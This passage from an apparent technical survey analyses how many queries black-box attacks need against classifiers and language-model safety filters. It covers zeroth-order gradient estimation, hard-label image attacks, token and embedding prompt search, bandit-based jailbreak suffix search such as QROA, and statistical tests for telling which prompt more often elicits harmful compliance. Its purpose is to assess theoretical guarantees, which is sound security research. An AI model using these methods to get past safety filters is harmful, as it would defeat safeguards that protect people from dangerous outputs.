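The factor *d* falls sharply if the gradient is sparse, meaning that only *s* of its *d* slopes are nonzero. Suppose only one of the 81,920 coordinates affects the score. After querying the starting point, the searcher changes the first half of the coordinates together and queries again. If the score changes, the relevant coordinate is in that half. Otherwise, it is in the other half. Repeating this halves the number of candidates with each query, so 17 queries after the first are enough to find the coordinate.

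When several coordinates are relevant, their effects can cancel. For example, slopes of 2 and −2 produce no change when the searcher moves both coordinates by the same amount. Random directions avoid this by giving each coordinate its own weight. Each pair of queries then gives one equation, in which a weighted sum of the unknown slopes equals the measured slope. Solving for 81,920 unknowns ordinarily takes 81,920 equations, but compressed sensing, a technique from signal processing, needs only about *s* log *d* when at most *s* unknowns are nonzero. It picks the solution with the smallest sum of absolute slopes, which requires no further queries.

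For *s* = 100, the formula gives 100 × ln 81,920, or about 1,130. The constant in front depends on the method and the accuracy required, so each gradient takes on the order of a thousand queries instead of 81,921. Many of these queries are needed to find which coordinates matter, since there are about 2¹¹⁰⁷ ways to choose 100 out of 81,920. If the same 100 coordinates matter throughout the search, each later gradient takes only 101 queries.

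The saving depends on two strong conditions. The values must be accurate enough for the equations to hold, and the other 81,820 slopes must be close to zero wherever the searcher estimates a gradient. The figure of 100 is an assumption for the example, and the theory gives no reason to expect it of a language model.

Even when the solution is sparse, a search that uses only function values can need many queries in high dimensions. Duchi and colleagues consider linear functions on a region that limits the sum of the absolute values of the *d* coordinates. Such a function has a minimum at a corner of the region, where only one coordinate is non-zero. The number of queries needed to find it grows only with the logarithm of *d* when each query returns the full gradient, but in proportion to *d*, apart from logarithmic factors, when queries return only function values, because the gradient itself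 can have *d* non-zero entries.

### Image classifiers, from scores to labels

Image classifiers suit this theory much better than language models because their inputs are already lists of numbers. Attackers look for a change to an image that makes the classifier mislabel it but is too small for a person to see. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. If the classifier returns its confidence in each label, the attacker can use that as a score and measure every slope with 3,073 queries. The 2017 attack ZOO is named after zeroth-order optimisation.

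Many commercial systems return only the most likely label. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces how attackers adapted. The early Boundary Attack took random steps along the boundary between two labels and used queries very inefficiently. Later attacks recovered a numerical score from the labels by measuring how far the original image must move in a given direction before its label changes. The attacker can find this distance by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in, and ten queries narrow that range to about a thousandth of its original width. In many cases the distance varies gradually with the direction, so the attacker can minimise it with standard zeroth-order methods.

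Sign-OPT saved queries by checking only whether a small change of direction brings the boundary nearer. One query at the old distance is enough to tell, provided the label changes only once along the new direction. Liu and colleagues say that one estimate of the slope usually uses 200 random directions, so each step takes at least 200 queries, compared with 3,073 for a complete gradient from scores. They describe budgets below 100 queries as limited. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous step and speeds up the search without improving the slope estimates.

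Other label-only attacks don't estimate slopes. They restrict the search to directions in which every entry is +1 or −1, so that each pixel value moves by the same amount, up or down. Liu and colleagues ask how many random directions of this type the attacker must draw to get one that roughly follows the gradient. They measure agreement by the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. Their theorem states that

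*m* ≥ ln(1/δ) × exp(*Cd*ζ²)

draws are enough to reach a cosine of ζ with probability 1 − δ, where *C* is a constant of at least 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, with *C* = 1, a cosine of 0.1 and an even chance of success, this comes to 1.5 × 10¹³ draws.

The theorem's number is sufficient but far higher than an attacker needs for a typical gradient. If the gradient is spread over many pixels, the cosine for a random draw is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√3,072, or 0.018. A cosine of at least 0.1 is about 5.5 standard deviations out and occurs roughly once in 65 million draws, so about 45 million draws would give an even chance of finding one.

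The theorem as printed is false for very sparse gradients. If only one component of the gradient is nonzero, every direction made of +1s and −1s has a cosine of 0.018 or −0.018 with the gradient, so no number of draws will produce a cosine of 0.1. The cosine is a poor measure in that case, because half of the directions already move the one relevant pixel value the right way.

Attackers also don't need to match the gradient closely. Liu and colleagues cite experiments with SignHunter, an earlier score-based attack, in which correct signs for the largest 20–30% of slopes were enough for success rates above 70% on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The guarantees describe how long it takes to approximate a gradient or reach a minimum, but an attacker only has to cross a boundary that may be close by.

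### How many labels an attacker must see

A lower bound for attacks on classifiers has to account for this easier goal. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) compares an outsider with an attacker who knows the classifier completely and can make it fail on some share of images with small changes. The paper defines query complexity as the smallest number of yes/no queries that lets the outsider make the classifier fail on at least half that share, with probability 99%. The outsider has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the training method, but not the training examples. After the last query, the outsider must choose one rule for changing images and apply it to all of them. This makes the problem closer to finding a universal jailbreak than to finding a prompt for a single request.

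Their main bound uses the same counting argument as the bound for one-bit searches. With *q* yes/no answers, the attacker can end up with at most 2^*q* different rules. Suppose that no single rule works against more than a fraction *p* of the classifiers that training might have produced. All the rules together then cover at most a fraction 2^*q* × *p*, so an attacker who wants to succeed with probability 1 − κ needs

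*q* ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/*p*).

If the best fixed rule works against one classifier in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries for a 99% chance of success. The bound is large only if training can produce a great many classifiers with different weaknesses.

Głuch and Urbanke illustrate this with points on two parallel lines, one line for each label. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives every new point the label of the closest training example, so its boundary wiggles depending on where those examples lie. A query in one place reveals almost nothing about the boundary further along, and the number of queries grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. If the boundary is a straight line instead, the attacker can find two points on it by repeated halving, and those determine the whole line, so the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of training examples. Both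 classifiers work in two dimensions, so *d* can't explain the difference in queries.

For a simple neural network that separates two concentric spheres, Głuch and Urbanke argue that the number of queries an attack needs grows at least in proportion to *d*. They prove this only for a simplified model, in which the network's errors form a single cap on one of the spheres, and conjecture that the real network is no easier to attack. The real network's boundary is an ellipsoid, which can be described completely with about *d*² numbers, so they expect about *d*² queries to be enough.

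They also show that, for some training methods, greater accuracy raises the lower bound only logarithmically. In an experiment they cite, a 500-dimensional version of this network had an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰ on ordinary inputs, but an attacker with full knowledge of the network could make it fail on half of them. If errors are equally likely everywhere, their formula gives a minimum of 64 queries. The attacker may need many more, but this argument can't establish a higher minimum.

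Finally, they describe a general defence that adds randomness to any accurate classifier. The number of queries it guarantees an attacker will need is proportional to *D*/(*ε*√*d*), where *D* is the distance between the classes, *ε* is the size of the change the attacker may make, and *d* is the number of dimensions. In 81,920 dimensions, √*d* is 286. Ignoring constants, a guarantee of even ten queries would hold only against changes smaller than 1/2,860 of the distance between the classes.

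## Which guarantees survive when the input is text

The guarantees for continuous inputs assume that the search can make arbitrarily small changes to an input. The smallest possible change to a prompt is to replace, add or delete one token, which may move the score a little, a lot or not at all. Several workarounds each keep part of the theory, but they differ in how many queries they need. Much of the evidence comes from harmless tasks, such as finding a prompt that helps a model sort film reviews.

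### Where continuity fails

A gradient is useful because it predicts the effect of a small step. If *f* is smooth with constant *L* and lower scores are better, a move Δ away from *x* raises *f* by at most

∇*f* · Δ + ½*L*‖Δ‖².

The first term is the predicted change, which is negative for a downhill move, and the second is the most that curvature can add to it. Halving the step halves the first term and quarters the second, so a searcher with continuous inputs can always find a step short enough to help. With text, Δ is the distance between the embeddings of two tokens, which the searcher can't shorten. If every available distance is greater than 2‖∇*f*‖/*L*, the bound doesn't guarantee that any swap helps.

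*Functional Homotopy* (Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) points out that distances between tokens can be large, which makes linear predictions less accurate than they are for small changes to an image. In the paper's tests, choosing tokens by gradient was only marginally better than choosing them at random. A black-box searcher can at best recover the same gradient, so using queries to estimate it seems hardly worthwhile.

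Older work on text classifiers shows that a gradient can identify which words a classifier is sensitive to even when it predicts the effect of individual swaps badly. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) tested attacks that reword up to 20% of the words in a text to make a classifier mislabel it. Choosing the new words by the gradient's linear prediction succeeded on 12.8% of news articles, 3.4% of emails and 9.1% of reviews. Testing each replacement on the classifier raised this to 28.4%, 24.9% and 45.0%. The best results came from using the gradient only to decide which words to change and then testing the replacements.

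If the distance between two prompts is the number of tokens in which they differ, every function of a prompt is continuous, so assuming continuity excludes no functions.

The interface is a further obstacle. Diao, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models*, note that commercial interfaces accept only discrete inputs, so a searcher who has optimised an embedding must turn it back into tokens before sending it. This rounding can undo the gain. Suppose a prompt has two positions, each token's embedding is a single number, 0 or 1, and the searcher wants to minimise

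*f*(*a*, *b*) = 100(*a* + *b* − 1.2)² + (*a* − *b*)².

This function is smooth and convex, with a minimum of 0 at *a* = *b* = 0.6. Rounding both numbers gives (1, 1), where *f* is 64. A search that starts at (0, 1), where *f* is 5, would therefore end at a worse point than it started from, even if it found the continuous minimum exactly before rounding.

### Trying every substitution

A searcher can avoid using gradients by testing every token at every position. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, one sweep takes 20 × 50,000 = 1,000,000 queries. Zhao, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Variance-Optimal Control Variates for Learning with Black-box Feedback*, describe this kind of query count as prohibitive when each query means running an AI agent.

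If the scores are exact, a sweep either finds the best single swap or shows that no single swap improves the prompt. This guarantee doesn't assume smoothness, so it holds however much a swap changes the score. The prompt may still be far from the success threshold, because two swaps can improve it together even when neither does alone.

When each position contributes separately to the score and the contributions are summed, a single sweep finds the best of all 10⁹⁴ prompts, because the searcher can take the best token for each position. When positions interact, the best token at one position depends on the tokens at the others, so the searcher has to sweep again after each swap, and 20 swaps take 20 million queries.

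Testing a random sample of swaps takes far fewer queries than testing them all. A sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one of the best 1%, whatever the size of the vocabulary. But the best 1% of a million swaps is 10,000, and perhaps only a dozen of those improve the score. A sample of 299 would then miss all twelve more than 99% of the time.

### Optimising a distribution over tokens

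The searcher can also adjust the probability of drawing each token at each position. These probabilities form a proposal distribution, from which the search draws its next prompt. Let *P*(*T*) be the probability of drawing prompt *T*, and let higher scores now be better. The searcher tries to raise the average score

*J* = sum over all prompts *T* of *P*(*T*) × *f*(*T*).

The average score, *J*, changes smoothly with the prompt probabilities even if the score *f* jumps from one prompt to the next. At least one prompt that the distribution can produce scores *J* or higher, so returning to text need not lower the score, whereas rounding an embedding to text can.

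The slope of *J* is the average of

*f*(*T*) × ∇log *P*(*T*),

which is known as the score-function gradient. The searcher draws a prompt, queries it, and multiplies its score by the direction that would make that prompt more likely. This gives an estimate that is right on average from one query, however many positions the prompt has.

Suppose one position has two possible tokens, A and B, and the probability of A is 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0 both are equally likely, and ∇log *P* is ½ for A and −½ for B. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the two possible estimates of the slope are ½ and 0, which average to the true value of ¼. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the slope at ¼ but changes the estimates to 50.5 and −50. The searcher would then need about 40,000 queries to bring the typical error of their average down to ¼. Subtracting a baseline of 100.5 from each score makes both estimates exactly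 ¼.

With many positions, no constant baseline removes all the noise, because the score depends on every token in the prompt. Suppose the score counts how many of *n* two-way choices are right and each choice is a coin toss. Even with the best constant baseline, the slope for one position is ¼, while the standard deviation of its estimate from one query is √(*n* − 1)/4. The searcher must average *n* − 1 queries before the error is as small as the slope, so the number of positions plays the role of the factor *d* in the continuous theory.

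A better baseline predicts the average score for each individual choice. Zhao and colleagues say earlier work showed that this baseline is the best possible when each choice has its own parameters, such as a separate table of probabilities for each position. They show that when one neural network produces all the choices, even a perfect prediction of these averages can leave far more variance than necessary, and they derive a correction that needs no extra queries.

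The score-function gradient is the estimator behind REINFORCE, the method that Qiu and colleagues linked to zeroth-order optimisation. Their proof covers normally distributed changes to a list of real numbers, but not tables of token probabilities. A continuous search can sample points closer and closer to a single point and still estimate the slope there, because neighbouring values differ slightly. But once a token distribution puts all its probability on one prompt, every query uses that prompt and the search learns nothing about the others.

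Methods for reducing variance do carry over to text. Qiu and colleagues propose using the average of recent scores as the baseline and reusing old queries in later estimates. Diao and colleagues had already subtracted an average score in their search for harmless prompts that improve a model's classification accuracy. They found that without this step, the variance made it hard for the search to converge. Each prompt had 50 tokens drawn from a list of 100 candidates, which allows 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, and they capped the search at 8,000 calls. With GPT-3 Babbage, an early OpenAI model, the prompts they found averaged 43.0 over eleven tasks, compared with 35.6 for hand-written prompts.

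This shows that a few thousand queries can find a better prompt in an enormous space, though the conditions were favourable. The training loss reflected the probability the model gave to the right label, so near misses were visible, and any improvement counted. Diao and colleagues also kept the candidate list between 50 and 200 entries because longer lists made the search unstable and sometimes caused it to diverge. A full vocabulary would also be hard to cover, since each query tries only one token per position and 8,000 queries can therefore test at most 16% of 50,000 tokens in any one position.

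The formal guarantee is weak at that scale. For noisy gradients, the standard theory guarantees a squared gradient below ε after a number of queries proportional to 1/ε². Suppose the scores lie between 0 and 1 and all 50,000 tokens start out equally likely at each of 20 positions. With the usual softmax parameters, the squared gradient at the start is at most 20/50,000, or 0.0004, so the search satisfies the guarantee for ε = 0.0004 before its first query. For any smaller ε, 1/ε² is above 6 million, not counting the constant factor.

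If every sampled prompt gets the same refusal, subtracting the average score leaves zeros, and the search has no direction to follow. Reformulating the problem as continuous doesn't weaken the counting bound, because each query still sends an actual prompt and returns an actual answer.

### Searching in embedding space

Another approach keeps the search continuous but reduces the number of dimensions. *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service* (2022) describes a search for continuous prompts, which have tens of thousands of coordinates, too many for a search without gradients. The method searches a much smaller space and uses a random projection to map each point to a full prompt. With 500 dimensions, for example, measuring a gradient takes 501 queries, compared with 81,921 for a 20-token prompt with 4,096 numbers per token.

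The projection alone does not reduce the total number of queries. A random 500-dimensional subspace of an 81,920-dimensional space captures on average 500/81,920, or 0.6%, of the gradient's squared length. The guaranteed progress per step falls by the same factor as the number of queries per step, so progress per query stays the same. The method needs fewer queries only if good prompts are unusually easy to reach within a random subspace. The paper relies on earlier evidence that large language models have this property, called low intrinsic dimensionality. The method also needs an interface that accepts embeddings.

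A company running its own model has that access. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) uses it to make a model's text less toxic. The method adds random changes to the embeddings of the user's prompt, scores the resulting continuations with a toxicity classifier, and estimates a gradient from the scores. The search usually takes fewer than four steps and stops once the toxicity score is below 0.5. On four models without safety training, the method reduced toxicity and, in most settings, balanced toxicity and fluency better than the other methods compared.

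Saglam and Kalogerias bound the average error of the gradient estimate by a constant times μ*L*(*Td*)^1.5, where *T* is the number of tokens and *d* the length of each embedding. For 20 tokens with embeddings of 4,096 numbers each, (*Td*)^1.5 is about 23 million, so the bound is useful only if μ is tiny or the toxicity score is extremely smooth. They acknowledge that one can't directly verify the smoothness assumptions through queries.

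Those assumptions are doubtful. If the model always picks its most probable token, a small change to the embeddings either leaves the text unchanged or flips a token, which makes the toxicity score jump. Random sampling smooths out these jumps on average, but the experiments used a temperature of 0.1, at which the model nearly always picks the most probable token. The results are evidence that the method works on these models, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

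*Localized Zeroth-Order Prompt Optimization* (Hu, Shu and colleagues, 2024) searches an embedding space but sends the model only text. A language model first writes candidate prompts for a harmless task, such as finding antonyms, and each candidate gets an embedding. The search fits a statistical model to the scores seen so far and estimates the slope from it, which usually takes no extra queries. It then moves along the slope and evaluates the candidate nearest to where it lands. With a budget of 165 evaluations, the method did best on 14 of 20 tasks. Each evaluation scores a prompt on a whole validation set, so the number of model calls is many times higher.

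Hu and colleagues found that 500 candidates were enough. Evaluating all 500 would guarantee finding the best one, and the search through embeddings needed about a third as many evaluations. The language model that wrote the list narrowed the search far more, by reducing all possible texts to 500 plausible ones.

Hu and colleagues got clearly worse results when they replaced the embeddings with random ones, which suggests that prompts with similar embeddings tend to get similar scores. They also give a bound on the error in the slope, assuming the scores follow a particular statistical model, but it doesn't cover the loss from moving to the nearest candidate.

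They argue that good local optima are common even though the best prompts are rare. Their evidence is that among 300 random prompts per task, many were more than 50% accurate and very few came close to 100%. This shows that decent prompts are common on those tasks, but not that they are local optima, which would require comparing each one with its neighbours. The share of decent prompts is more useful to know for a search that only has to cross a threshold. But we can't infer the share for a request that a model has been trained to refuse from the share for a harmless task.

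### When greedy search comes close to the best

Suppose the searcher may change up to 20 words in a 100-word text and has one replacement ready for each word. Greedy search tests every available change, keeps the one that raises the score most, and repeats until it has changed 20 words. This takes 100 + 99 + … + 81 = 1,810 queries, whereas testing every possible set of 20 words would take about 5 × 10²⁰.

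Greedy search comes with a guarantee if the score has two properties. Let *f*(*S*) be the gain in score from making all the changes in the set *S*, so that making no changes gives 0. The score is monotone if adding a change never lowers it. It is submodular if returns diminish, meaning that a change adds at least as much to a small set of changes as to any larger set containing it:

*f*(*S* ∪ {*x*}) − *f*(*S*) ≥ *f*(*T* ∪ {*x*}) − *f*(*T*) whenever *S* is part of *T* and *x* is not in *T*.

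Under these conditions, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best gain possible with *m* changes. At any step, adding all *m* changes from the best set would close the gap between the current gain and the best one. Because returns diminish, at least one of those changes would close at least 1/*m* of the gap by itself. Greedy search picks the change that adds the most, so each step leaves at most 1 − 1/*m* of the gap. After *m* steps, at most (1 − 1/*m*)^*m* of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e.

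Lei and colleagues apply this to text classifiers. They allow several replacements per word and define *f*(*S*) as the best score from any combination of replacements at the positions in *S*. This makes *f* monotone, since the attacker can leave a word unchanged, but evaluating *f* can take many queries. With 15 alternatives for each of five words, computing a single value of *f* means checking 16⁵, or about a million, combinations. They state their guarantee in evaluations of *f*, which may be far fewer than the queries needed.

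They state two theorems about which classifiers are submodular. One is about a simplified convolutional network in which each filter responds to a short window of words. It assumes that the windows don't overlap, that the output weights aren't negative and that no replacement lowers a filter's input. As printed, the theorem is false. Suppose one filter covers two words and uses the ReLU function, which the paper explicitly allows. ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The filter's input starts at −1, and replacing either word adds 1. Either replacement alone leaves the output at 0, but both together raise it to 1. The second replacement therefore adds more than the first, which violates the diminishing returns that submodularity requires.

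The other theorem is sound but covers only recurrent networks that carry a single number from word to word, with positive weights and an activation function that rises ever more slowly. ReLU doesn't qualify, and tanh and the sigmoid qualify only for positive inputs. The classifiers in the experiments had three-word filters or 512 hidden units, so neither theorem explains the results.

Diminishing returns would be a very strong assumption for a safety filter that answers only "blocked" or "not blocked". The guarantee would apply only if a combination of changes never succeeds unless one of them succeeds on its own, because under submodularity changes that each gain 0 alone also gain 0 together. With a graded score the assumption is less extreme, but the guaranteed 63% of the best gain may still fall below the judge's threshold.

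### How structure sets the cost

Computer scientists use standard functions on strings of bits to study how interactions affect a search. The table compares the best possible method with simple local search, which flips a random bit and keeps the change unless the score falls. As before, the hidden string has 312 bits.

| What the score reveals | Simple local search | Best possible method |
|---|---|---|
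| How many bits are right | about 1,750 | 37 to about 75 |
| How many bits are right before the first wrong one | about 48,700 | about 156 |
| How many bits are right, but 0 when only one or two are wrong | on the order of 30 million | 37 to about 75 |

Local search improves the score by flipping any wrong bit when the bits are independent. If the bits must be fixed in order, only flipping the first wrong bit improves the score, and a random flip hits that bit once in 312 tries on average. The best method flips many bits at once, because it can work out from the total score which flips helped.

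The last row is a jump function, which has a gap just before the solution. Local search climbs until three bits are wrong. Any one-bit flip then either lowers the score or leads into the gap, so the search has to flip exactly the right three bits together, out of about 5 million possible sets of three. The figure in the table is therefore for a version that sometimes flips several bits at once. Buzdalov and colleagues explain that many classic heuristics need on the order of *n*^(ℓ+1) queries when the gap has width ℓ.

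The gap barely affects the best method, which queries strings that are about half right, where the score is still informative, works out the hidden string from those scores and sends it directly. A search may therefore stall because it uses the wrong method, even when the target isn't especially hard. The figure of 75 is the leading term of a bound for long strings, so it is only approximate for 312 bits.

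This shortcut works only if the counts indicate where the solution is. Buzdalov and colleagues describe a variant by Jansen that places the solution at an unknown point inside the gap. Every method then needs on the order of *n*^(ℓ−1) queries when ℓ is fixed, which is again about 30 million for ℓ = 4.

These functions are only analogies for safety filters. A system with several layers, where a prompt must pass one layer before the next has any visible effect, resembles the bits that must be fixed in order. A target that gives identical refusals until several changes occur together resembles the gap. The query count depends on the size of the gap and the number of relevant choices, and neither analogy determines them.

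### Images as input

Many current models also accept images, which fit the continuous theory much better than text does. Each colour value in a standard image has 256 levels, so the smallest step is 0.4% of the range, and rounding moves a value by at most half a step. Chen, Wang and Wei (2024) observe in *Zer0-Jack* that these values are close enough together to treat as continuous, so zeroth-order estimates can work on images if the target reveals output probabilities.

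The number of dimensions remains a problem, since a 224 × 224 pixel image has 150,528 colour values and measuring every slope would take 150,529 queries. Smooth inputs also don't guarantee useful feedback. If a target returns only text and refuses every slightly altered image in the same words, the score is as flat as it would be for a written prompt. Removing output probabilities from an interface, as Google has done with its newer Gemini models, therefore takes away much of the advantage of searching over images.

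### What applies to a real safety filter

The lower bounds from counting and from searching a haystack apply to text unchanged, because they don't depend on distances between inputs. They also apply to neural networks as a class. A single artificial neuron can respond to exactly one string of *n* bits, if each matching bit adds to the neuron's input and the threshold is just below the total for a perfect match. Any guarantee for all neural networks would therefore have to cover the haystack case, where only one input succeeds.

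In a related result about computation, Wang and colleagues prove that finding a prompt with a desired effect is NP-hard if one assumes nothing about the model, because even a two-layer network can encode a class of logic puzzles for which no fast general method is known. This applies even to a searcher who has the weights, but it doesn't give a minimum number of queries. They infer that efficient methods probably have to exploit the structure of the particular problem. Trained language models may have plenty of such structure, so the result doesn't show that any particular model is hard to attack.

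The guarantee for sweeps holds for text when the scores are exact, and the guarantee for token distributions holds when the scores are bounded. Both are weak because they allow the search to stop at a local optimum. The 63% guarantee for greedy search requires diminishing returns, which none of the work described above has shown for a modern language model. The fast rates for convex functions don't apply to text, and for an embedding search they can only suggest how the number of queries might grow with the number of dimensions.

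None of these theorems gives the number of queries needed to get past a real safety filter. To apply one, someone would have to show that the filter's scores satisfy its assumptions, such as smoothness or submodularity, over the prompts in question. An outsider can't do that with queries alone, because any feasible number of them leaves almost every prompt untested. Disproving an assumption is much easier. For example, four exact scores can refute submodularity, the assumption of diminishing returns: one for the original prompt, one for each of two changes, and one for both changes together.

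## The cost of telling which of two prompts is better

After each change to a prompt, an adaptive search has to decide whether the change helped. This is hard in two cases. If the target samples its answers, the results are noisy, and the searcher has to send both prompts many times to compare them. If the target blocks every nearby prompt every time, the search is on a plateau, and repeating queries doesn't help because every result is the same.

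### Noise and plateaus

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured the noise in four small open models. Each model received each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (settings for how random the sampling is). A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of requests got different labels on different runs. At temperature zero, which turns off random sampling, 5–12% still did. Larsen attributes this to small calculation differences on graphics processors and to inconsistency in the judge.

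The other 72–82% of requests got the same label all 20 times, usually a refusal. Twenty runs are too few to tell whether this is a plateau, because a request that succeeds 1% of the time fails 20 times in a row in 82% of cases. Larsen also tested plain requests from public test sets, so the results don't show how much the answers differ between slight variations of one prompt, which a search depends on.

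A classifier with a fixed threshold can produce an exact plateau, where every prompt the searcher tries is blocked and another block gives almost no information. Work at the UK's AI Security Institute has shown that adaptive search is still possible with one-bit answers, but the searcher has to find prompts for which the answer changes.

### How many queries one comparison takes

Suppose the current prompt succeeds 1% of the time and a changed version succeeds 2% of the time. A standard test has a 5% significance level, which is the chance of reporting a difference between two equally good prompts, and 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the real difference. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, a guide for heart and chest surgeons, give a formula for the number of trials each option needs:

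*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, *p̄* is their average, and 1.96 and 0.842 are the values for 5% significance and 80% power. For success rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives 2,319 queries per prompt, or 4,638 in total.

| Success rates compared | Queries per prompt |
|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | about 100 |
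| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1% and 1.5% | about 7,800 |
| 1% and 1.1% | about 163,000 |

The random error in a measured rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of queries, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many queries. The increase from 2,300 to 7,800 is slightly less than fourfold because measurements of a 1.5% rate vary less than measurements of a 2% rate. When both rates are tiny, noise hinders the search as much as a plateau does, since telling one success in a million from two in a million takes about 24 million queries per prompt.

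A searcher who wants a single harmful answer doesn't need this test. The test would produce about 70 successes, whereas repeating the weaker prompt would produce one after 100 queries on average. The test is useful to someone who wants a prompt that works reliably or on many requests. It is also useful when "success" means partial progress, such as an answer that isn't a flat refusal.

Errors also accumulate over a long search. Suppose a searcher tests 1,000 changes, of which ten double the success rate and the rest do nothing. The test detects about eight of the ten, but it also accepts about 25 useless changes, because it has a 5% false alarm rate and half of the false alarms favour the new prompt. The search takes more than two million queries, and about three-quarters of the changes it accepts do nothing.

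### Stopping early

A sequential test checks the evidence after every query and stops once it is strong enough. Suppose the searcher knows that the current prompt succeeds 1% of the time and wants to know whether a new one succeeds 1% or 2% of the time. In Abraham Wald's test from the 1940s, each success doubles the odds in favour of 2%, because a success is twice as likely at that rate, and each failure lowers the odds by about 1%. Starting from even odds, the searcher accepts the new prompt at 32 to 1 in favour and rejects it at about 5 to 1 against, which keeps the error rates close to those above. If the first 157 queries all fail, the searcher rejects the new prompt.

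A fixed-size test of the same question takes 979 queries. The sequential test averages just under 500 if the true rate is 1% and roughly 700 if it is 2%. It saves more queries on bad prompts, which are most of the prompts a search tries.

Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, compare the two kinds of test when the permitted error δ is very small. Suppose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the searcher knows the two averages, which differ by Δ, but not which prompt has which. A fixed-size test then needs about (8σ²/Δ²) × ln(1/δ) queries, and Wald's test needs a quarter of that.

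Searchers rarely know the averages in advance. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that without knowing them, the fourfold reduction in queries disappears, and the best sequential test also needs about 8σ²/Δ² × ln(1/δ) queries. For yes/no results, it needs slightly more than the best fixed-size test. But with a fixed-size test, the searcher must choose the number of queries before knowing the difference. Someone who plans 2,319 queries per prompt to detect a rise from 1% to 2% wastes most of them if the new prompt succeeds 10% of the time, while a sequential test would stop early.

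### Choosing among many prompts

Finding the best of several options from noisy trials is called best-arm identification. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. Each option is an arm with an unknown average payout, and each trial is a pull. An arm's gap Δₐ is the difference between its average and the best arm's average. For the best arm itself, it is the lead over the runner-up. The difficulty of the problem depends on the sum of the inverse squared gaps,

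*H* = sum over all arms *a* of 1/Δₐ²,

so the few options close to the best can account for most of the queries.

Kaufmann and colleagues prove a lower bound for every method that picks the best arm with error probability at most δ, whatever the averages are. With the arms numbered from best to worst and δ no greater than 0.15, the average number of queries is at least

[1/*D*(1, 2) + sum over *a* ≥ 2 of 1/*D*(*a*, 1)] × ln(1/(2.4δ)).

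*D*(*a*, *b*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the results of arms *a* and *b*, this time in natural logarithms instead of bits. For normally distributed scores it equals Δ²/(2σ²), which is where the inverse squared gaps come from.

If one of 100 prompts succeeds 2% of the time, another 1% and the other 98 only 0.1%, the bound is about 14,000 queries for an error of 5%. Testing every prompt equally often takes at least 68,000, because all 100 then get as many queries as it takes to separate the top two. An adaptive method can drop the 98 poor prompts much earlier.

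The proven upper limits on the number of trials that actual methods need are much higher than the lower bound. For LUCB, a standard method, Kaufmann and colleagues cite an upper limit of 292 × *H* × ln(1/δ) for small δ. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) tightens the lower bound and works out what share of the trials each arm should get.

Searchers with a fixed query budget can use sequential halving, which divides the budget into equal rounds and drops the worse half of the prompts after each one. *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to prompts for harmless tasks. With 64 prompts and 3,840 queries, every prompt gets 10 queries in the first round, and the two finalists get 320 each in the sixth. Testing all the prompts equally would give each one 60. Shi and colleagues report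 average gains of 3–16% over earlier selection methods for the basic versions of their approach.

The method would work badly when successes are rare. A prompt that succeeds 2% of the time has an 82% chance of failing on all of its first ten queries, so the first cut would be close to random.

### Treating every prompt as an arm

*Towards Universal and Black-Box Query-Response Only Attack on LLMs with QROA* (Jawad, Chenik and Brunel, 2024) treats jailbreak search as a bandit problem. Each arm is a suffix, a string of tokens added to the end of a harmful request. The reward is a judge's score, from 0 to 1, for the model's answer. A single score is noisy, so the search tries to maximise the average score.

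Ten-token suffixes drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 give 10⁴⁰ arms. The lower bound adds a term for every arm, so a searcher who learned about each suffix separately could never finish. QROA instead trains a surrogate model on past scores to predict the scores of untried suffixes, and sends the target only the most promising ones. The bound no longer applies in that form because one query provides information about many arms. This works only if the surrogate can find a pattern in the scores, which it can't do on a plateau.

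Shi and colleagues take a similar approach when they have many candidates, using embeddings to share results between similar prompts. When the budget was too small to test every prompt once, this improved results by 16–45% on average over comparable methods.

QROA adapts the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's estimated score and tries the arm with the highest total. Shi and colleagues argue that such rules are a poor fit for prompt selection because they are designed to maximise the total reward collected during the search. A method for finding the best arm would spend more queries on telling close competitors apart. Their objection matters less for a jailbreak search that can stop at its first success, since the search doesn't have to identify the best prompt.

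### Signals that make each comparison cheaper

A searcher who sees token probabilities needs one query per prompt to detect a rise from 1% to 2% in the chance of a compliant opening, while a searcher who sees only sampled answers needs 2,319. However, the probability describes only the opening, and a model can begin to comply and then refuse.

Graded scores also help if they rise before the search succeeds. For averages, Hickey and colleagues give the formula

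*n* = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.842)² / Δ².

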